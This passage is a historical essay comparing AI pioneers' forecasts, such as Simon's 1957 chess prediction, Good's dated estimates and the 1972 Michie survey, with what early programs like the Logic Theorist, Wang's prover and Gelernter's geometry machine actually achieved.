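# Forecasts by AI practitioners and the performance of their programs in the late twentieth century

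## Early AI programs and the gap between forecast and result

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist who had helped found the field of artificial intelligence (AI), predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program he had built with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recorded both events in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), two years before Simon's deadline.

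Simon was a practitioner, someone who built AI programs or led a laboratory that did. Critics, journalists and futurists also made forecasts about AI, but they had no programs of their own to compare with their forecasts. Practitioners' forecasts about chess were among their more modest ones. Their boldest were about human-level AI, a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people do, though each forecaster worded the idea differently.

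The chess game does not show how large the gap between forecast and result was, or what caused it, which is a separate question. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), an angry reply, Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that nobody had fully debugged the program that lost. If so, the defeat makes the gap look wider than it was. The size of the gap also depends on which forecast is considered. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The record on human-level AI is worse. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, found that none of the AI systems then in commercial use had shown general human intelligence. Whatever its size, the gap could have several causes. A program can play bad chess because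 its method is hopeless, because the computer is slow, or because of a programming error.

### The Dartmouth workshop and the first laboratories

Artificial intelligence took its name from a funding request written in August 1955 by John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of these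 goals in one summer.

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) acknowledged that existing computers may have been too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But it said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the hardware.

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the workshop, which took place in the summer of 1956 and was looser than planned. It ran for six to eight weeks, and only McCarthy, Minsky and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. On a typical day, three to eight people attended. Newell and Simon brought a program called the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in symbolic logic.

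Three laboratories came to dominate the field. Newell and Simon worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University) in Pittsburgh. McCarthy and Minsky set up an AI project at MIT in September 1957, under a spoken agreement that gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded a laboratory there.

Almost all the money for early AI programs came from the military. The Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist through the RAND Corporation, a research institute it had established, and the Navy supported other work at Carnegie. Funding grew after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. According to the National Research Council, one ARPA project at MIT had a budget of $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on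 AI, with few specific objectives.

Military funding for AI was not unusual in the 1950s, when military agencies supplied about 80 percent of all federal research and development funding. But AI was unusually dependent on its sponsors. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh attributes this to the fact that a handful of laboratories did most of the work, needed large and expensive computers, and for decades produced little with clear commercial potential. The field's health therefore depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close, though this doesn't show that anyone forecast in bad faith.

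### Symbols and search

Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon all favoured what is now called symbolic AI, which represents facts as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. The Logic Theorist is a clear example. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe loading it with four rules of inference and the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. One axiom is "(p or p) implies p". The rule of substitution allows the program to replace every p with another expression, such as "p or q", to produce a new true statement. The program can do this without any information in the computer's memory about what p stands for.

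Applying a rule is easy, but choosing which rule to apply to which expression at each step of a proof is hard. A program could try every possibility, but Newell and colleagues estimated that the best exhaustive method they had devised would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The Logic Theorist instead used heuristic search, in which rules of thumb (heuristics) decide which possible steps towards a goal to try. Because rules of thumb are fallible, the program could miss a proof that existed, and it stopped after working for some time without success.

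### The combinatorial explosion

Board games show why search needs heuristics. Papert considers it plausible that an average position offers about 30 legal moves in chess and about 7 in checkers. If a program examines every possible sequence of six moves, counting each player's turn as one move, it must examine 7^6 = 117,649 sequences in checkers and 30^6 = 729 million in chess. Chess therefore requires about 6,200 times as many sequences, although each position offers only about four times as many moves.

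The RAND computer that ran the Logic Theorist performed about 15,000 operations a second. If it could examine a sequence in a single operation (a very generous assumption), the checkers search would take about eight seconds and the chess search thirteen and a half hours. Searching two moves deeper in chess would take more than a year. This exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger is called the combinatorial explosion.

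In chess, a computer a thousand times faster can extend an exhaustive search by only about two moves. Discarding moves helps much more. Early chess programs often searched only moves that a filter judged "plausible". If the filter kept 5 moves out of 30 at every turn, looking six moves ahead would mean examining 15,625 sequences instead of 729 million. But the filter may discard the best move, so the quality of play depends on how well the filter selects moves.

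In logic, too, slightly longer proofs took much longer to find. Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist one theorem to prove under three conditions. With all the earlier theorems of the chapter in memory, the program found a one-step proof in about ten seconds. With the axioms and just one helpful earlier theorem, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes, about ninety times as long. With the axioms alone, it failed.

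Later theory suggested that the difficulty was general. AI researchers applied computational complexity theory to their test problems and found that many of the central ones, in planning, learning and reasoning as well as games, were NP-complete or worse. No known method avoided explosive growth in every case of such problems. Methods could still work well on some cases and fail on others, which is roughly what researchers went on to find. The explosion does not by itself explain the gap between forecast and result. It could mean that programs needed cleverer heuristics, more knowledge to guide the search, or much faster machines, and practitioners drew all three conclusions.

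### Microworlds, expert systems and neural networks

Researchers can limit the combinatorial explosion by building and demonstrating a program in a microworld, a deliberately simplified domain. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known example, SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis. A user typed questions and commands in English about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and an imaginary robot arm moved the blocks. Because there were so few objects and actions, the program could connect each verb directly to code that carried it out. It was unclear whether anything learned from the simulated table would apply to ordinary conversation.

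An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists to one kind of problem, such as working out the structure of a chemical compound (DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965) or diagnosing blood infections (MYCIN, begun there in 1972). To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system gave a wrong answer, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, who led this work at Stanford, maintained that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could perform as well as a highly capable professional.

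A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns the strengths of the connections from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. Some early neural networks were purpose-built machines, the most famous of which was Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes its crude 400-pixel camera, which fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights that drove eight outputs. During training, the machine automatically strengthened some weights and weakened others to better fit the sample images.

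"Neuron nets" had been on the Dartmouth agenda, and Minsky had written a doctoral thesis on them. But in 1969 Minsky and Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers removed that limit, but researchers then needed a way to adjust the weights deep inside the network. A well-known 1986 paper presented one, called back-propagation. By then the main AI textbooks left neural networks out or dismissed them in a sentence or two, and most of the work on them went on under other names. The record of "AI" between the 1960s and the 1980s is therefore mainly about symbolic programs.

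### From Dartmouth to Deep Blue

Most of the main dates in AI after the 1956 workshop mark changes of mind among its sponsors. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for that work dried up. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a sceptical survey of AI to Britain's Science Research Council, and around the same time the US Congress tied military research funding more closely to military needs.

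Many accounts date a first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from 1974 to 1980. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, denies that there was one. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI almost tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Both sides may be right about different things, since membership does not measure budgets at the few elite laboratories, where any cuts would have fallen hardest.

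Expert systems set off a commercial boom in the early 1980s. Japan launched its Fifth Generation computing project, and DARPA responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing programme, committing $1 billion over a planned ten years. Historians agree that an AI winter followed in the late 1980s. The market for specialised AI workstations collapsed, DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. The field was still in this slump, with few sponsors interested in AI, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The win fulfilled Simon's chess forecast forty years after he made it.

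### Five explanations

In 1968, Papert sorted the possible obstacles into the limits of any finite machine, inadequate theory, too little money for programming and memory, and too few talented people. The explanations that critics, practitioners and historians have since offered for the gap fall into similar categories, with one addition.

- Dreyfus held that the approach was wrong, because digital computer programs leave out forms of thinking on which human intelligence depends.
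- Another explanation is that the field lacked concepts, and so had to wait for conceptual breakthroughs, meaning new ideas about how to represent, reason or learn.
- Feigenbaum and others blamed missing knowledge: programs could reason well enough but held far too few facts about the world.
- On a fourth account the methods were broadly sound and the computers were too slow and too small to show it.
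- The last explanation looks to the researchers' own conduct and circumstances, and holds that the way they named, demonstrated and funded their programs made modest results look like the start of something much larger.

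## What practitioners predicted, and how many shared the optimism

Simon made his chess prediction and three others on 14 November 1957, in a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to management problems such as scheduling a factory's production. The content of the speech was joint work with Newell, and the society's journal published it early the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

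The speech was about problems that operations research could not yet handle. Simon called a problem well structured if someone could state it in numbers and solve it with a known, practical method of calculation, and ill structured otherwise. For example, a sick-leave policy consists of words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon conceded that most decisions executives face are ill structured, including most of the important ones. But he claimed that heuristic programs were about to begin to handle them, because programmers could now give any large, fast computer intuition, insight and the ability to learn.

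The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage in which Simon gave his evidence. He warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few", and then went through them. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist found proofs, and its makers also used it to predict how people would behave when they solved the same problems. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew the rudiments of chess. ILLIAC, at the University of Illinois, composed music that a competent judge had told Simon was aesthetically interesting. On this basis, and because research was moving fast, he made four predictions for the next ten years:

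- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of what such programs are like.

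Each of Simon's predictions had a forerunner among the programs he had just listed, and most had only one. He assumed that once a program could do a little of something, one that did it well would follow within a few years.

Simon also made a broader, undated prediction that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, finds it unclear what Simon meant. He thinks that, together with the four dated predictions, it sounds like optimism that highly general AI would arrive within a few decades.

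Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Newell also had a post, objected almost at once; his letter reached the journal on 20 March 1958, according to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). In *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), Bellman offered a rule he called the Principle of Optimism to anyone who wanted to become an honoured prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions." In their *Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell took him to mean that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered the three charges in turn.

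In a paper with Shaw that year, which Dreyfus quotes, they repeated the predictions about mathematics and music and added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power still needed. This was a stronger claim than a predicted date, because it implied that the field already had the ideas it needed and only had to extend them. Some contemporaries were bolder still. A Russian cyberneticist called the ten-year estimate for chess "conservative", and Fred Gruenberger, also at RAND, suggested aiming for a program that played better than any human could.

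The first forecast to fail outright had a much shorter deadline. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry, recalled that three years earlier most people had thought such a program would not exist by 1960. He added that hardly any expert would now dispute that machines would be proving "interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". Dreyfus, writing in 1965, recorded that the 1963 deadline had been missed. Gelernter argued that the sceptics had been wrong about geometry and so would be wrong about number theory, but success in geometry is little evidence of how hard number theory is.

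### Forecasts of human-level AI

Early researchers cared about chess and theorem proving partly because they thought these skills would reveal how intelligence works in general. Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck later wrote that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. On that view, a ten-year forecast for chess implied that human-level AI would follow soon after.

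Simon's best-known forecast of human-level AI dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He was trying to predict which jobs people would hold in 1980, and expected comparative advantage to determine them. For example, if a machine did clerical work a hundred times as fast as a person and drove a digger twice as fast, a firm with only a few machines would gain most by using them for clerical work and leaving the digging to people. Simon thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work with rough surroundings, such as some manual jobs and driving earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

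Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level AI at all. I̶t̶ supports him only in part.

Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from how people and machines would divide the work "economically". Comparative advantage bears only on the division of work, and would apply even if machines were better at everything. Read literally, his technological claim is still a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, but he clearly did not expect people to be out of work by then.

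I. J. Good gave more dates than anyone else in this period, and he kept changing them. He was a mathematician and cryptologist rather than a builder of AI programs, so he is only loosely a practitioner. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that a "really useful artificial brain" would be built within a century. If so, he guessed, it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. He expected that people could then have the machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. By 1965 he was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.

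| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by the end of the century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | 14 to 34 |

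Good's central date moved sixteen years later in the eight years between 1962 and 1970, though the comparison is rough because the targets differ somewhat. His reasoning in 1962 helps to explain the early dates. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and he treated everything after that as a matter of expense. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby to cost many times as much, and one at the level of the baby Newton only a small percentage more. He estimated the total at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

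Minsky was less specific, writing in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33 then and died in 2016, so the forecast covered more than half a century. The word "may" also makes it hard to call false. He was firmer in 1967, when he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

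McCarthy's early expectations are known mainly from later accounts. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. At a conference in 2006, McCarthy said the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser guesses from this that McCarthy's early hopes were much like Simon's and Minsky's.

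### The quotation in Life magazine

Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast that people attribute to him. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted him as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this timetable somewhat wishful and often asked for fifteen years instead, but that all agreed such a machine would come.

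Minsky denied the quotation. Two histories of the field, by McCorduck and by Daniel Crevier, report that he wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made the words up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that the laboratory was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. He also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

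The article also contains plain errors. Darrach misspelt Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that, with the right equipment, the robot could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, gathering rocks and laying planks across crevices, but according to Crevier it could barely navigate straight corridors.

All this makes Darrach a poor witness, but it does not settle what Minsky expected in 1970. Muehlhauser could not find the text of the rebuttal. Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest endorsement Muehlhauser found is from 1981. Minsky's 1967 forecast is better evidence because he published it himself. Without the Life quotation, his predicted timetable is a generation rather than a few years, which is still optimistic.

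### Doubters inside and outside the field

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention how soon human-level AI might come. He suggests that researchers who doubted it would come soon may have had less reason to write about the question than Simon and Minsky did. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, is the clearest example of a cautious insider. At a panel discussion in 1961 he described a chart on which a friend, the mathematician Ed Moore, had arranged computer scientists by how strongly they believed that machines could think. Moore had put Shannon slightly towards the believers' end, but Shannon told the panel that attempts to simulate thought had so far met with "but qualified success". He explained that a computer can imitate any machine that someone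 can describe exactly, but nobody could describe the brain that way. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components, rather than single ones, carried out each function.

Two years later Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He was much more doubtful that machines would become smarter than people, and placed that problem "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it".

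John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and said he was no expert on computers, was more sceptical than Shannon. At the 1961 discussion, McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it rested on the computers of the day. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. A Samsung smartphone of the mid-2010s was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Minsky was also willing to bet that the 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a human. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it.

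Even some cautious forecasts gave dates that now look early. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that people and computers would work in partnership for years before machines could do much thinking alone. He cited an Air Force study group that expected this to take until 1980 for problems of military significance. Simon's forecast was also for 1980, but its target was far more ambitious. Licklider allowed that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred.

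### The 1972 survey

The first known survey about when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the estimates of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's reading of the published table, 27 percent expected this within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later still.

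AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, says almost all the respondents expected more than twenty years. That seems to conflict with the 27 percent, but most of the 27 percent probably chose "20 years" itself. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the respondents seem to have had only five options. Someone who expected thirty-five years might therefore have answered fifty.

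The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Almost all later surveys up to 2015 had a shorter median, typically thirty to forty years. Grace counts 63 respondents rather than 67, but that is still far more than the eleven people whose other pre-1980 forecasts she could find in the main collection. She argues that if the survey and the famous forecasts disagree, the famous forecasters are the outliers.

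That is fair for 1972 but not necessarily for 1957 or 1965. The respondents had seen fifteen years of slow progress since the Dartmouth workshop, and the most optimistic forecasts were made before most of that period. Nobody surveyed the field in those earlier years. More than a quarter of the respondents still expected human-level AI by 1992, so the optimists were a minority but not a tiny one. The survey did not measure how confident the respondents were.

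### What the collected forecasts can show

The main collection of individual forecasts began with a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, identified 95 that implied a date for human-level AI and assigned each a single year. They found no evidence for the popular belief that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. The most common forecasts placed AI 15 to 25 years away, consistent with the popular belief that it is always that far off.

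Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset has no column separating experts from non-experts. It has several columns for how each person arrived at a forecast, including one for "expert authority". That column is marked for 62 forecasts and unmarked for 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala had reported. Both agreed that this was an error.

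The column records whether a forecast relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Darrach, who wrote the Life article, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups because they had made several forecasts and justified them differently. With forecasts sorted this way, it is not surprising that the two groups looked alike.

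Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by occupation. In his figures, "AGI" means researchers working on artificial general intelligence, a later term for roughly what "human-level AI" means in this report.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
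| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though the numbers are small, as Armstrong stressed. AI researchers in general were only half as likely as AGI researchers to name a date 10 to 25 years away. Because the table compares people's expectations and not their accuracy, the correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than non-experts but doesn't establish that they predict better.

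The mistaken finding also appears in a later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). Armstrong and colleagues also reached a conclusion that does not depend on the spreadsheet: the Dartmouth proposal, although wildly inaccurate, would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. By any reasonable measure, its forecasts should have been better than those of Dreyfus, an outsider, but they turned out worse. Muehlhauser is less forgiving. He guesses that if he had studied the field for fewer than fifteen hours and spoken mostly with optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism, but that after more than forty hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he cannot know how the arguments would have looked without hindsight.

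Using an edited version of the dataset, AI Impacts (2015) found that the six earliest forecasts all gave a shorter wait than the dataset's median of 30 years. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6 percent of the time. The founders therefore seem to have been unusually optimistic, at least in public.

People with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups, about half the surveys gave later dates than the statements and the rest roughly matched, for an overall difference of around a decade. These comparisons use recent data, but if the same bias existed in the 1950s and 1960s, ordinary researchers of the time expected a longer wait than the famous forecasters did, though nobody can say how much longer.

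Muehlhauser adds that the collection is not very diverse. About 70 percent of the forecasts come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for MIRI gathered the forecasts, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to that circle of futurists. Researchers with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts, so the popularity of dates 15 to 25 years away may reflect who was easy to find as well as how people think about the future.

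### Fewer dates after 1970

The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. Muehlhauser takes the low count as a sign that researchers had stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The count alone is weak evidence, since he considers the collection biased and came across several forecasts that it had missed.

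Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited the MIT laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing very quickly. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, he recalled, the problems looked harder because methods that worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. Crevier wrote that older researchers realized during the 1970s that their schedule had been far too optimistic, and that some later warned younger colleagues against overclaiming.

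The boom of the early 1980s did not revive the old forecasts on anything like the same scale. Its promises were mostly about expert systems, which companies bought for narrow tasks. The best-known early success, R1, configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Many senior researchers were uneasy about the excitement. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune magazine that when money was scarce the field had been locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration", and he worried that romantic expectations would again end in disappointment. At a panel discussion in 1984, close to the peak of the boom, the AI scientist Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI winter", a phrase AI researchers introduced as a warning to themselves.

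### Recent forecasts that were too cautious

In the 2020s, by contrast, AI researchers often underestimated progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two large surveys from 2022 and 2023. The median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Such large changes in one year suggest that progress had surprised many respondents.

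Some forecasts about particular tasks were too optimistic, and others were clearly too pessimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the years forecast for various AI milestones with the years AI reached them. The forecasts had machines beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and folding laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, but neither had happened when the magazine compiled its list. The forecast for answering simple factual questions better than an expert was one year too early. The forecasts gave 2026 both for writing standard sorting algorithms in Python and for giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer, but AI reached these milestones in 2021 and 2022 respectively.

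## What the programs of 1956 to 1975 could do

When Simon told his audience in 1957 that there were already machines that think, learn and create, his best example was the Logic Theorist. It had been running on a computer for little more than a year. Before that, Newell and Simon had tested it by hand, with Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students each acting as one component of the machine.

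### Proving theorems

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into the statement once it substituted other expressions for the variables. If it found none, it tried detachment, which means proving q by finding a known theorem "p implies q" and then proving p. It could also chain implications, proving "p implies r" from "p implies q" and "q implies r". Both methods left a new and, with luck, easier problem, which the program again tried to solve by substitution.

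Theorem 2.45 of *Principia Mathematica*, which the Logic Theorist took twelve minutes to prove, illustrates the difficulty. It states that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. An earlier theorem, 2.16, states that if p implies q, then p is false whenever q is false. Substituting "p or q" for q makes the second half of 2.16 identical to 2.45. By detachment, it then remains only to prove that p implies "p or q", which is theorem 2.2 and was already on the list.

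Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter. For each one, it could use all the earlier theorems, whether or not it had proved them. It proved 38. Most of the other attempts ran out of time or memory, and one theorem was beyond its methods. It also found a proof of a later theorem, 2.85, that was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Russell was delighted, but the Journal of Symbolic Logic rejected the proof because the theorem was so elementary.

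Nobody seems to have run the first published version of the program on a computer until Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, rebuilt the imaginary machine for which Newell and Simon wrote it. Moews had to repair several bugs, including one that sent the program into an endless loop of substitutions. The repaired version proves 40 of the chapter's first 52 theorems, so the famous score looks sound. But it falls short of Newell and Simon's forecast of May 1956, when they wrote that their hand simulations suggested the program would prove the chapter's theorems.

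The logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems by computer in under five minutes. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, his 1960 account of three programs he wrote at IBM in the summer of 1958, describes a method that uses no rules of thumb. The first program removes one logical connective at a time until only single letters remain, at which point it can check directly whether the statement holds. Theorem 2.45 could fail only if "p or q" were false while p was true. But "p or q" is false only when p and q are both false, so p would have to be both true and false, which is impossible. The procedure always ends in a proof or a disproof. It took about three seconds for 2.45, nearly all of it spent reading in the problem and printing the answer.

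Wang thought this exposed "a fundamental inadequacy" in the Logic Theorist. Its makers' estimate that an exhaustive search would take thousands of years was based on a very inefficient automatic method. Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, largely agrees, and notes that a result published in 1921 had already supplied a simple alternative. But Davis, who wrote one of the first theorem-proving programs, thinks Wang missed the purpose of the Logic Theorist, which was to imitate how a person looks for a proof rather than to produce proofs efficiently.

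Part of the difference in speed came from the programming language. *A Fortran-Compiled List-Processing Language*, by the team behind an early geometry program, put Wang's program at between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as fast as the Logic Theorist. The Logic Theorist ran in an interpreted language, so the computer had to decode each instruction every time it carried it out, and that alone would have slowed the program greatly.

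Wang's success was also narrower than it looked. His programs eventually proved nearly 400 theorems, including all those in *Principia* that use the words "all" and "some" but otherwise belong to pure logic. No general method can decide every statement of that kind, but Wang's worked, as he pointed out, because the theorems in the book all have an especially simple form. Another of his programs generated statements and looked for interesting theorems among them. In an hour it tested about 14,000 statements and kept about 1,000, but Wang was disappointed that far too many of these were trivial. Simon had predicted that a computer would discover an important theorem, and this program could not identify one. Even so, Wang expected his approach to lead to machine proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future".

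The next large advance came in 1965, when the logician J. A. Robinson published resolution, an elegant and easily programmed rule of inference that is enough on its own for all of this wider logic. But Davis notes that a program using only this rule could easily generate many thousands of statements without reaching a proof. The combinatorial explosion had returned, and researchers again needed something like heuristics to decide which statements to try first.

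### The geometry machine and a proof from antiquity

Gelernter's program for school geometry, which ran at IBM in 1959, could not use Wang's kind of solution because the complete procedure for deciding statements in plane geometry was too slow to be practical. The program instead worked backwards through subproblems, as the Logic Theorist did, but it also checked each subproblem against a diagram stored as a set of coordinates. If a possible route to a proof required two angles to be equal and they were plainly unequal in the diagram, the program could drop that route without trying to prove them equal. It also used symmetry to shorten proofs.

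Gelernter's program is best known for a proof it probably did not discover. Schools usually prove Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by drawing an extra line down the middle. Around 1960, a proof without this line began to circulate as a computer's discovery. It compares triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. Side AB of the first equals side AC of the second, side AC equals side AB, and the angle between the two sides is the same in both, so the triangles match and angle B equals angle C. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby credited Gelernter's program with the proof and wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice it.

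Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus of Alexandria had published the proof in about AD 300. He made fun of Ashby's excitement but did not question that a machine had found the proof again, as the mathematician Michael Deakin later did. *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 1990) quotes a writer who asked why none of the millions of children taught the usual proof had ever discovered the computer's. At least one schoolchild did find it, in an examination, and the examiner marked it wrong. According to ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012), which reports Deakin's findings, Minsky told the New Yorker in 1981 that he had produced the proof himself "by hand simulation of what a machine might do".

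A person following a program's rules on paper can show that the rules lead to a proof. Such a demonstration is much weaker evidence than a computer run, because a person can skip the thousands of useless steps that a machine would have to try.

### The General Problem Solver

In 1959, Newell, Shaw and Simon described their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept its method separate from any particular subject. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and used a table to find an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it could not yet apply the operation, its new goal was to make the operation possible.

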